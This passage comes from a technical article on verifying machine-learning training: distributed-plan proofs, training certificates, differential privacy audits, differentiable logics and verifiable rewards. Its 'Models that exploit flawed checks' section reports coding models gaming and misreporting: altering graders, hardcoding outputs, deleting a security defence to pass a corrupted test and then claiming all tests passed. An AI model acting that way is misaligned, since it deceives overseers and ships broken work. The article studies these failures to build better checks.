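4. It shrinks the tensors in each stage.
5. It has a solver search for a counterexample, here a case in which the inputs to a stage match but the outputs differ. If none exists, the stage is proved.

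Dividing the computation into stages keeps the formulas short enough for the solver. If every stage produces matching outputs whenever its inputs match, then so does the whole sequence, even across all 126 layers of a model like Llama 3 405B. The solver can also check many stages in parallel.

Shrinking the tensors works because neural networks repeat the same computations. In a product of two matrices with thousands of rows, the same formula produces every entry, so checking a few entries is enough. But the tensors must not become too small, because a sum of one term involves no addition, and a plan that wrongly omits the addition of partial results would pass the check. TrainVerify therefore keeps at least two entries wherever the model computes a sum. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations with this regular structure, equality for the shrunken tensors implies equality at full size.

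The TrainVerify paper also reports 26 known bugs of this kind in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, counted from the training frameworks' change logs and issue pages. Most came from splitting an operation wrongly or from faulty communication between GPUs. When 14 of these bugs were recreated in training plans for the smallest Llama 3 model, TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler. In one, the example code could split a long text among several GPUs without splitting the table of word positions to match, so each GPU treated its part as the beginning of a text.

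For the largest models, TrainVerify took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and 9.0 hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048 GPUs, using one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. In an earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues reported 47 and 31 hours on a different machine, where memory allowed fewer solvers to run in parallel. Even the longer times are short compared with a training run of several weeks. However, the plans came from nnScaler, not from the companies that trained these models, and the DeepSeek plan only approximates the official division of work.

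A TrainVerify proof has several limits. It assumes that the single-device model is correct, so a distributed plan that reproduces a mistake in that model still passes verification. It uses real numbers and ignores rounding. It does not cover kernels, communication libraries or memory handling, which puts two of the paper's seven bug categories out of scope. TrainVerify also needs a framework that produces an explicit graph. Megatron-LM does not produce one, so its bugs had to be recreated in nnScaler.

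Some frameworks also deliberately depart from the single-device model. DeepSeek-V3's training restricts which machines may process a given token, to reduce communication. TrainVerify lets users replace such a shortcut with the unrestricted computation, but the proof then applies to a slightly different program from the one that runs.

### Two implementations of the same model

Developers often write the same model twice, once in a readable library and once in a fast one for serving users. The specification is again that both compute the same function, but nobody has recorded how their parts correspond. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that finds the correspondence by running both versions and matching their intermediate results. For the language model GPT-2, Emerge found that one library stores certain weight matrices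 with rows and columns swapped, then proposed a general rule for translating one library's operation into the other's.

Emerge checks each proposed rule with a solver where it can, and tests the rule on random inputs if it involves a kernel whose inner workings are hidden. A verdict of "equivalent" may therefore rest partly on tests, although the tool reports which rules it proved. Zhan and colleagues compared Hugging Face Transformers with vLLM, a library for fast serving. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that the developers confirmed. It currently compares only the code that produces answers, not the code that computes gradients.

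### Plumbline: testing every stage of a run

Amazon uses a broader system that proves nothing. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, check each stage of a language model's training against a reference that does not come from the code under test. Their definition of correct training, slightly shortened, is as follows:

| Part of the run | Correct training means | Reference |
|---|---|---|
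| Software | The job runs the declared versions of the framework and its libraries | The framework's own declarations |
| Communication | Each joint operation, such as an all-reduce, gives the right result on every GPU | A known formula |
| Data | Training presents conversations as they appear in use, and the loss covers the text the model generates | The official template and tokenizer |
| Loading | The model in memory is the released model | The released files |
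| Weight update | The loss averages over the right tokens, and the update follows the chosen settings | A recalculation with more digits |
| One training step | Gradients and loss match up to measured noise | An independent implementation of the model |
| Saving and resuming | A resumed run continues from the saved state | The state at the time of saving |
| Export and serving | The exported model is the trained one and works in the official format | The released model on the same serving software |
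| Whole run | Training follows its recipe and stays stable to the end | The published recipe |

Most rows are precise enough for a program to check, and several require bit-for-bit agreement. Only the last row has no definite right answer, because nobody knows in advance what weights a full training run should produce.

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied these checks to five recent models in three frameworks and found 61 problems. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss fell as usual. The checks that compare one part of a run with a reference were the first to detect 29 of the silent problems. At least 16 silent problems occurred in runs that passed the whole-run check, so watching a loss curve would not have revealed them.

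Four of the problems show how proof and testing complement each other:

- One model's query-normalisation weights received eight times their proper gradient. Eight GPUs had already added their partial results, and the framework then added the eight identical totals again. TrainVerify's equation would be false for such a plan.
- While loading gpt-oss-20b, a framework swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the model's 32 experts (parallel sub-networks). The matrices were square, so a check on shapes could not notice. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, and the run passed the whole-run check. A single-device plan and a distributed plan would both have received the same wrong weights, so a proof that they are equal would still hold.
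- A framework stored weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with few digits, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000005 rounds away to nothing. In real arithmetic the same update is correct.
- The data code for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not trained to stop. Any gradient theorem would hold for the loss as the code defined it.

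Wen and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that compare one plan or setting with another. When a framework adds support for a new model, all its settings share the new code, so a fault in that code can affect both sides of the comparison. They instead take references from the model's official release, which works only if the release contains a usable implementation. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash release did not, and Plumbline produced no verdict on that model's layers.

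The check on a single training step also shows what testing gives up. If g is the gradient from the framework and g′ the one from the reference, Plumbline computes the relative error

s = ‖g − g′‖ / ‖g′‖

where ‖·‖ is the overall length of a list of numbers. The step fails if s is more than four times the measured noise, which is the larger of the variation between repeated runs and the effect of using fewer digits. In the cases examined, runs of the standard recipe without known defects stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, and defective steps that failed were at 4.35 times or more. That is a narrow margin, and a defect small enough to stay under the limit passes. The check also covers one step, a few of the model's layers and a fixed set of examples, whereas TrainVerify's equation holds for every input.

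### Certificates that a run took place

A company may prove its training plan correct and then train on something else. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address outsiders who want evidence that a particular run produced a particular model. Here the specification applies to each step of the run:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

After step i, the weights θ and optimiser state s must be what the declared update f produces from the previous weights, the previous state and the data batch dᵢ. The trainer's software records hashes of all these objects in a chain, where each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check that f gives the recorded result.

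Random replay takes little computation because it checks only a sample of the steps, and it is more likely to catch cheating when more steps are forged. If the software replays each step with a probability of 1%, a single forged step escapes 99% of the time, but the chance that 500 forged steps all escape is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Someone could instead alter the weights between two recorded steps. The fingerprints of the weights are designed so that such a change either shows up in them or has to affect a great many weights, which makes it easier to detect. For a model with two billion weights, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

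A stricter alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done as stated without revealing its inputs. Liu and Sharma consider this too slow for now, citing a method that takes up to a second per update for a model with ten million weights. Their own fast version is less secure because it relies on an obfuscated program on the trainer's computer, which they assume the trainer cannot imitate or modify.

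The certificate also doesn't show whether f is a good update. If the declared code contains the eightfold gradient, running that code as declared still produces a valid certificate.

### Correct training of a bad model

All these specifications take the data and the objective as given. For example, if the true relation in the earlier model, which predicts w · x, is y = 2x, but someone recorded the example x = 3 with y = −6 instead of 6, the gradient at w = 1 is 2 · 3 · (3 + 6) = 54. Training therefore lowers w, which approaches −2 with a suitable step size. The trained model then predicts the wrong sign for every non-zero x, even though every gradient was computed correctly.

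A bank that trains on the loan table with swapped labels gets the same kind of result, even if its gradient routine is proved correct, its distributed training plan is verified and the run has a certificate. These proofs also don't limit how much the model reveals about any one borrower, which depends on the training algorithm. And they don't establish that a low average error is the right goal for the bank.

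## Training algorithms: the guarantee of differential privacy

A model trained on a loan table may reveal something about the people in the table, even if its training code has no errors. Differential privacy limits how much the model can reveal about them. It is a specification for the training algorithm, so it covers every model the algorithm could produce. It does not specify which function the algorithm should learn.

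### What the definition requires

Let M be a training algorithm that makes random choices. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, such as the loan table with and without the row of a borrower named Anna. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if

for all such D, D′ and all S: P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

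Here S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would reject Anna's next application. Suppose ε = 2 and δ is too small to matter. If training without Anna's row produces such a model 1% of the time, training with it does so at most e² · 1% of the time, or about 7.4%. The guarantee also holds with D and D′ swapped, so training with her row must produce such a model at least about 0.14% of the time.

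The limit is looser for more likely outcomes. If Anna's chance of rejection is 20% without her row, it could rise to 89% with it, because the 80% chance of approval could fall by a factor of 7.4, to about 11%. With ε = 0.1, a 1% chance could rise only to 1.1%, and a 20% chance to 22%.

The term δ allows rare failures, which can be severe. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, point out that an algorithm can publish the entire secret database with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

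Differential privacy is a partial specification, since an algorithm that ignores the data and returns random weights satisfies it with ε = 0. Nobody can check it by inspecting a finished model, because it concerns the probabilities of outcomes across possible training runs. But it holds for all datasets, including ones that nobody has seen. Wing rejected a requirement this broad for accuracy, since no useful model is accurate on every distribution. An algorithm can meet it for privacy because it can limit a record's influence without knowing what the record contains.

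The guarantee also covers anything computed from the model. If a chatbot's answers depend on the private data only through the model's weights, they reveal no more about Anna than the weights do.

### How noisy gradient descent meets it

Abadi and colleagues modified ordinary training so that each step hides the contribution of any single example. One step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch. Each of the N examples enters it independently with probability q.
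2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer: g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients. Then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total.

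In the earlier model with a single weight, the example x = 3, y = 6 had the gradient −18, and the same example with the wrong sign for y had the gradient 54. If C = 10, these gradients are clipped to −10 and 10, so either example can change the sum by at most 10. If σ = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 40, which hides a change of 10 fairly well. But if the clipped gradients of 1,000 examples have the same sign, their sum is about 10,000, and the noise barely affects it. Training can therefore learn what many examples have in common.

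This example also shows why δ is necessary. Suppose the noisy sum follows a bell curve centred on 0 without Anna's record and on 10 with it. At a result of 50, the second curve is 1.3 times as high as the first, and at 200 it is 3.4 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as the result increases, so no finite ε covers every result. But even with Anna's record, the probability of a result above 200 is only about one in a million, and δ allows for such cases.

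Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more. For a result o, the privacy loss is

c(o) = ln(P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o])

with probability densities in place of probabilities for bell-curve noise. Simply adding the worst case of every step gives a very pessimistic total, because the noise is unlikely to favour an observer every time. Abadi and colleagues instead track the logarithm of the average of e^(λc) for many values of λ. These logarithms add up over the steps. If α(λ) is their total, the whole run satisfies the definition for any ε with

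δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε)

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with 10,000 steps, q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier accounting method gave ε ≈ 9.34, which allows probabilities to grow by a factor of more than 11,000. The new method gave ε ≈ 1.26, a factor of 3.5. The algorithm and its noise are the same in both cases, so the smaller ε comes entirely from a better proof.

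### VaultGemma

Google used noisy gradient descent to train VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion weights, from scratch. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training data came to 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is close to the reciprocal of the number of records.

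Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". This claim is somewhat stronger than the formula, under which the probability of a revealing answer can grow by a factor of 7.4, but a test of the finished model supports it. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, while every earlier Gemma model trained without this protection reproduced some passages.

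Privacy reduced the model's accuracy considerably. The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without differential privacy, and with the much older GPT-2 (scores in per cent):

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
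| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma performs comparably to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than differential privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

The training settings may explain why private training takes so much computation. Each of the billion weights received noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 C, and the combined noise has a length of about 19,000 C. To make this noise small relative to the gradients, the team used batches of about 518,000 sequences, whose clipped gradients have a combined length of at most 518,000 C, and much less if they point in different directions. Sinha and McKenna therefore advise training a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than one would without privacy.

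### An audit that refuted a stated guarantee

The proof for noisy gradient descent assumes that the program clips correctly and adds the right amount of noise. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a program that violated this assumption. The program trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a stated privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001.

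They turned the definition into a test. If an attacker tries to tell from a model whether a certain image was in its training data, the rate of correct "yes" answers (TPR) and the rate of false ones (FPR) must satisfy

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Tramèr and colleagues took an image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus this image. Their attacker guessed that a model had been trained on the image whenever the model's error on it was below 2.64. This gave 174 false alarms in the first group, so the stated guarantee allowed at most about 216 correct guesses in the second, but the attacker made 4,922. Even allowing generously for chance, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value.

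The fault was that the program added too little noise. It averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before clipping. One image could still change the batch gradient by the full clipping limit. But the code also divided the limit by 4,096 when it calculated the noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. A proof that the gradient code is correct would not have revealed this fault. With the right amount of noise, the model was significantly less accurate.

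An audit of this kind can refute a guarantee but can't establish one, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. Training thousands of copies is also infeasible for a large language model. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies a method that needs only one training run. A guesser looks at the result and tries to tell which of many known records were in the data. For some algorithms, this method appears to underestimate the true privacy loss.

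*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a program's internal steps. The tool runs the program on two datasets that differ in one record, reusing the first run's random choices and noisy results in the second. Only the inputs to the noise steps should then differ between the runs, and by no more than the program assumes. The tool found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries.

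One possible bug was in Opacus, a widely used library for noisy gradient descent, which divided by a batch size calculated from the exact number of records. If the datasets D and D′ differ by the presence of one record, that number is private, and using it leaks information, though this matters mainly for small datasets. If they differ by the replacement of a record, they have the same size, so using it leaks nothing extra. Whether this was a bug therefore depends on which version of the definition the library is meant to satisfy.

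The tool found no violation in JAX-Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise code. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only the library, not Google's whole training pipeline.

### SampCert and the proofs that exist so far

De Medeiros and colleagues went further than testing and built SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. It addresses the fact that a correct algorithm can lose its privacy guarantee if the noise does not have the distribution assumed in the proof. Programs usually draw noise as floating-point numbers, and rounding leaves gaps between the possible results. Some results may then be possible only if Anna's record is in the data, so anyone who sees one of them knows that she is included.

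SampCert avoids rounding by drawing whole numbers. One of its programs returns the number z with a probability proportional to

e^(−|z|/t)

where t sets the amount of noise. Suppose the program adds this noise to a count of borrowers, which Anna's record changes by at most 1. This shifts the distribution by at most one place, and so changes the probability of each result by a factor of at most e^(1/t). The noisy count therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1/t and δ = 0. Lean checks this argument and also checks that the program really produces the stated distribution. To use the theorem, a developer must first prove how much one record can change the count. This is the kind of step that went wrong in the program Tramèr and colleagues audited.

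Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's verified noise generators, which ran more than twice as fast as an existing implementation in one comparison. Amazon had not deployed SampCert's verified queries, such as private histograms, because they were harder to fit into its database software. SampCert relies on a small amount of unverified code to turn Lean programs into ones that ordinary systems can run. It does not verify the training of neural networks.

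*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) has since given a machine-checked proof for a form of noisy gradient descent with random batches. The proof's bound on ε is loose, so the algorithm probably requires more noise than necessary. The algorithm also adds noise to each example's gradient instead of once per batch. The theorem assumes real-valued noise, which computers cannot sample exactly. Neither proof covers the program that trained VaultGemma.

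### Repeated facts, truth, fairness and harm

Differential privacy protects individual records, so it may not adequately protect a person who appears in many of them. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For seven records together, the factor e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a practical limit. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, found that VaultGemma could complete some widely repeated passages word for word, though less often than comparable models trained without differential privacy. This is consistent with the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom.

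The definition also doesn't require what the model learns to be true. A bank could swap the labels in the loan table, train on it, and still fully satisfy the definition. Privacy can make a model less truthful, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. Of VaultGemma's claims, 39.5% passed this check, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same mix of training data but about twice as many weights. A version of GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before the Wikipedia articles existed.

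In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε = 13 or less, the model did not learn even those facts. These thresholds may not carry over to training with far more data and larger batches. But some loss of rare facts follows from the definition of differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, including one that is the only source of a fact.

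Noisy gradient descent can also harm small groups. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that it can amplify existing biases. If a loan table contains 50,000 employed applicants and 50 self-employed ones, the noise may hide a pattern specific to the 50 while leaving the majority's pattern clear. The definition of differential privacy does not refer to the model's error on either group.

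The privacy guarantee also permits harmful outputs. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn an insult or a dangerous instruction that occurs in thousands of sequences, because what it learns does not depend on any one of them. The VaultGemma team separately filtered the training data to reduce unsafe text. The guarantee does not require or verify this filtering.

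## Training objectives: tests, proof checkers and formulas as rewards

The training objective, a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize, specifies which function the model should learn, whereas differential privacy limits how much the model may depend on any one record. Engineers can build a specification into the objective by translating a formula into a penalty, or by running a checker on the model's answers and rewarding those that pass. The specification then influences what the model learns, but the trained model may still violate it.

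### From a formula to a penalty

Suppose a model takes a number x and returns a number y, and its specification is

if x > 0 then y ≥ 1

For a given model, this is either true or false. Gradient descent can't use a truth value, because it has no slope to follow. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turn a formula into a number measuring how badly the model violates it. Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, presented an early one. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare it with several others and give its main rules:

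- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either part holds

Since y ≥ 1 means 1 ≤ y, the example becomes the penalty max(0, 1 − y), which applies only where x is positive. If the model returns 0.4 at x = 2, the penalty is 0.6, and training can reduce it by raising y. If the model returns 1.5 at x = 3, the penalty is 0. The average penalty over the two points is 0.3.

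A low average can hide a violation. If 999 points have no penalty and one has a penalty of 0.5, the average is only 0.0005. Even an average of exactly zero covers only the points that went into it, so training can reach an average penalty of zero on a specification that the model cannot satisfy. For example, the model y = w · x with w = 1 has no penalty on the training inputs 1, 2 and 3, but at x = 0.5 it returns 0.5, which violates the specification. No weight makes this model meet the specification, because for any positive w the input x = 1/(2w) gives y = 0.5.

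Training can also search for bad inputs instead of waiting for the data to contain them. Affeldt and colleagues write this objective as a worst case:

min over w of (max over allowed x of penalty(w, x))

A search program starts near a training example and follows the slope of the penalty uphill to find an input where the penalty is high. Training then changes the weights to reduce the penalty at that input. However, the search can miss the worst input. Engineers also usually add the penalty to the ordinary prediction error, so training may leave a small violation in place if it makes the predictions more accurate.

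Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that the loss never reaches zero in practice, so the theorem doesn't establish what a low value means. They developed a logic in which formulas hold to a degree, and proved that the loss measures this degree for formulas without "for all". They also argue that a yes-or-no verdict is unreasonable when two nearly identical functions fall on opposite sides of a limit. That is a fair point when a model returns 0.999 and the specification requires y ≥ 1, but an engineer whose other proofs rely on that bound still needs the yes-or-no answer.

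### The property trained for and the property verified

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes training and verification as separate pipelines. Engineers write a property twice, as a loss function for training and as a query for a verifier, and nothing ensures that the two versions are equivalent. The query is often written in the VNN-LIB format, where a one-line formula can take up a couple of thousand lines.

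Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) examined such a mismatch in image classifiers in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. They wanted local robustness, meaning that the model's answer stays the same when a given image changes slightly. This requires the right class to keep the highest score. But the highest-scoring class changes abruptly, with no slope, so DL2 instead requires the right class to score above 0.52.

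If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the stand-in implies the real property, because no other class can then score more than 0.48. However, the networks in the experiment left out the usual last step that turns scores into probabilities, because the verifier could not handle it, so the implication no longer strictly applied. On small pictures of clothing, a network trained for the stand-in met the real property on only 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary network. A network trained for a different property, which limits how fast the outputs may change as the input changes, reached 34.0%.

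### Vehicle: one specification for both

Cordeiro and colleagues propose a single specification language from which a compiler produces both versions. In their main example, Vehicle, an engineer writes a property once, and Vehicle translates it into a loss for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement that an interactive theorem prover can use. According to the original paper, *Vehicle* (2024), engineers can write the property in ordinary units such as metres, although the network receives rescaled numbers.

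Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use Vehicle for a simulated car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. A network f receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, and returns a change in its sideways velocity. The specification is

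for all x₀, x₁: if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25 then |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

If the readings are x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0.5, the car is drifting away from the middle of the road, and the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, which steers it back. In a separate proof, completed in four theorem provers, Daggitt and colleagues showed that no controller that meets this specification lets the car leave the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

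The theorem prover relies on Marabou's result instead of analysing the network itself. With two of the four provers, Vehicle also checks a hash of the network file, so that nobody can swap the network unnoticed. The drawback is that users have to trust Vehicle's compiler to translate the property correctly.

A shared formula removes one source of error, but a low penalty still proves nothing. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and used the same robustness formula for the penalty and for verification through Vehicle. They first attacked each network by searching for a violation near each test image, then ran the verifier on a sample of the images. The table shows how often each logic's networks passed:

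| Logic behind the penalty | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% |
| QLL (the new logic) | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The verifier did not prove the property for any image on the Gödel networks, even though these networks scored best under attack. It timed out on only 0.4% of the images and found a violation near almost every image. The attack probably missed violations because it follows the slope of the penalty, which is often zero in Gödel logic.

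QLL avoids flat slopes in two ways. Its values continue below zero once a condition holds, so training keeps moving the model away from a violation. And where Gödel logic scores "A and B" by the worse part alone, QLL combines the two violations a and b smoothly:

(1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

With p = 5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the first part accounts for 62% of the slope and the second for 38%, so training works on both. As p grows, the result approaches the larger of a and b.

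The 46.0% is an average over five runs that varied widely (standard deviation 23.2 percentage points). Flinkow and colleagues have no proof that a given QLL loss implies the property, and they call their experiments purely demonstrative. A better penalty makes verification more likely to succeed, but the guarantee comes from the verifier.

### Rewards from a checker

A formula over numbers is little help when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, but another program can often check such an output. Developers of language models use this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective, which amounts to maximising

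E[verify(answer)] − β · D

verify returns 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over tasks and the model's answers. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the weight of D. The checker doesn't have to be differentiable, because training only compares answers that passed with answers that failed.

In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to the same task, and the program calculates for each one

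(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers pass, this gives each passing answer 1.73 and each failing answer −0.58. Training then makes answers like the passing ones more likely and answers like the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the task is to recognise leap years, and the tests require "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 2023. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes both tests, although it is wrong about 1900. A program that answers "yes" only for 2024 also passes both. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states more generally that passing the tests is necessary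 but not sufficient for correctness.

For mathematics, the checker can be a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes. A correct statement is "for every number n there is a prime larger than n". If the person accidentally writes "for every prime p there is a number larger than p", the model can prove it in one line by choosing p + 1, and it earns the full reward without proving that there are infinitely many primes.

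*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls such rewards reliable and "not directly manipulable" by the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that there is no learned judge to fool, and names only one way to fail, which is an answer that passes the check without being correct. Many failures fit that description, as the leap-year programs illustrate. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correct answer had to get a whole series of replacements right, but the checker read only the last pair. Answers that were right only at the end earned the same reward as correct answers, so the reward could not steer training toward the correct ones.

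A reward can be misleading even when the verifier behind it is sound. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. The reward gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed verification, so the model could raise its score without writing more programs that passed. The reward rose quickly during the run, which made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. The paper concludes that the rise shows the model improved at the scoring procedure, but not necessarily at the original tasks.

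An average reward, like the average penalty, doesn't guarantee anything about the model's next answer. But if the checker is also available after training, users can run it on each answer they receive. For example, a proof that Lean accepts is valid no matter how the model that wrote it was trained.

### Models that exploit flawed checks

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) summarises recent evidence that leading coding models exploit flawed checks. Some have altered the programs that grade them or written the expected outputs directly into their code. When researchers deliberately corrupted tests so that they contradicted the task, models commonly did the same instead of reporting the contradiction. In one case, the task explicitly asked the model to preserve a security defence, but the model removed it to satisfy a corrupted test, then reported that all tests had passed. The paper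 also cites evidence that models which learn to exploit checks during training can later misbehave in other ways, such as interfering with safety mechanisms.

The usual reply is that these are faults in particular checks, and that better checks leave less to exploit. More tests would rule out both bad leap-year programs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* examines audits as a correction for faulty rewards, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* builds on the fact that a failed test is much more reliable evidence that a solution is wrong than a passed test is that it is right. Neither idea helps if a test contradicts the task, because a correct solution then fails.

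### SpecGuard: proving that a test contradicts its task

SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before a coding model starts work. It treats the written task description as correct and the tests as possibly wrong, and tries to prove that no program f can satisfy both:

not (there is an f such that Spec(f) and Test(f))

Language models do the translating, in three steps:

1. One model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can also run as a program.
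2. A second model translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. A third model writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the specification and compares the result with the one the test requires.

Lean then checks whether at least one test disagrees with the specification. In one task, the web framework Django should print years with four digits, and a corrupted test requires "001" for the year 1. The specification produces "0001", so Lean can certify the conflict. If SpecGuard can't connect a test to the specification, it returns "inconclusive".

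Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, after corrupting a test in each. Using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard certified a conflict in 51.1% of runs, detected one without a complete proof in another 5.9%, wrongly found none in 8.1% and was inconclusive in 34.9%. When the same model judged each task on its own, with a majority vote over five attempts, it detected slightly more conflicts (60.2%) and raised fewer false alarms on uncorrupted tasks (2.3% against 6.0%), but it declared the other 39.8% of the corrupted tasks free of conflict. SpecGuard's main advantages are that anyone can recheck its certificates and that it often reports when its result is inconclusive.

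The results depend on whether the issue text specifies the behaviour that the corrupted test assertion checks. SpecGuard certified 55.0% of the conflicts when the text specifies that behaviour and 32.0% when it doesn't. In the second group, 56.9% of runs were inconclusive, which is the right verdict because the task description doesn't determine the answer. The 32.0% is not clearly a success, because the specifications behind those certificates must have taken the missing requirement from outside the issue text, presumably from the existing code, which may itself be wrong.

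An audit of 99 wrong verdicts traced 69% to the connector, 20% to wrong or overly narrow specifications and 8% to the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. A separate audit of 60 certificates found 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. One certificate concerned a test that wrongly required an error message. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "fails" without reading what the test required. The verdict was correct and Lean accepted the proof, but the theorem was unrelated to the test.

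Biyani and Dvijotham also ran SpecGuard on 22 real cases from GitHub in which people had reported a wrong test. It found a conflict in nine, eight of them with a certificate, and was inconclusive in twelve. They did not measure whether models cheat less when SpecGuard screens their tasks, so the claim that better checks reduce exploitation is plausible but untested here. They also cite an argument that no single checker can fully capture what developers want.

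### How well language models write specifications

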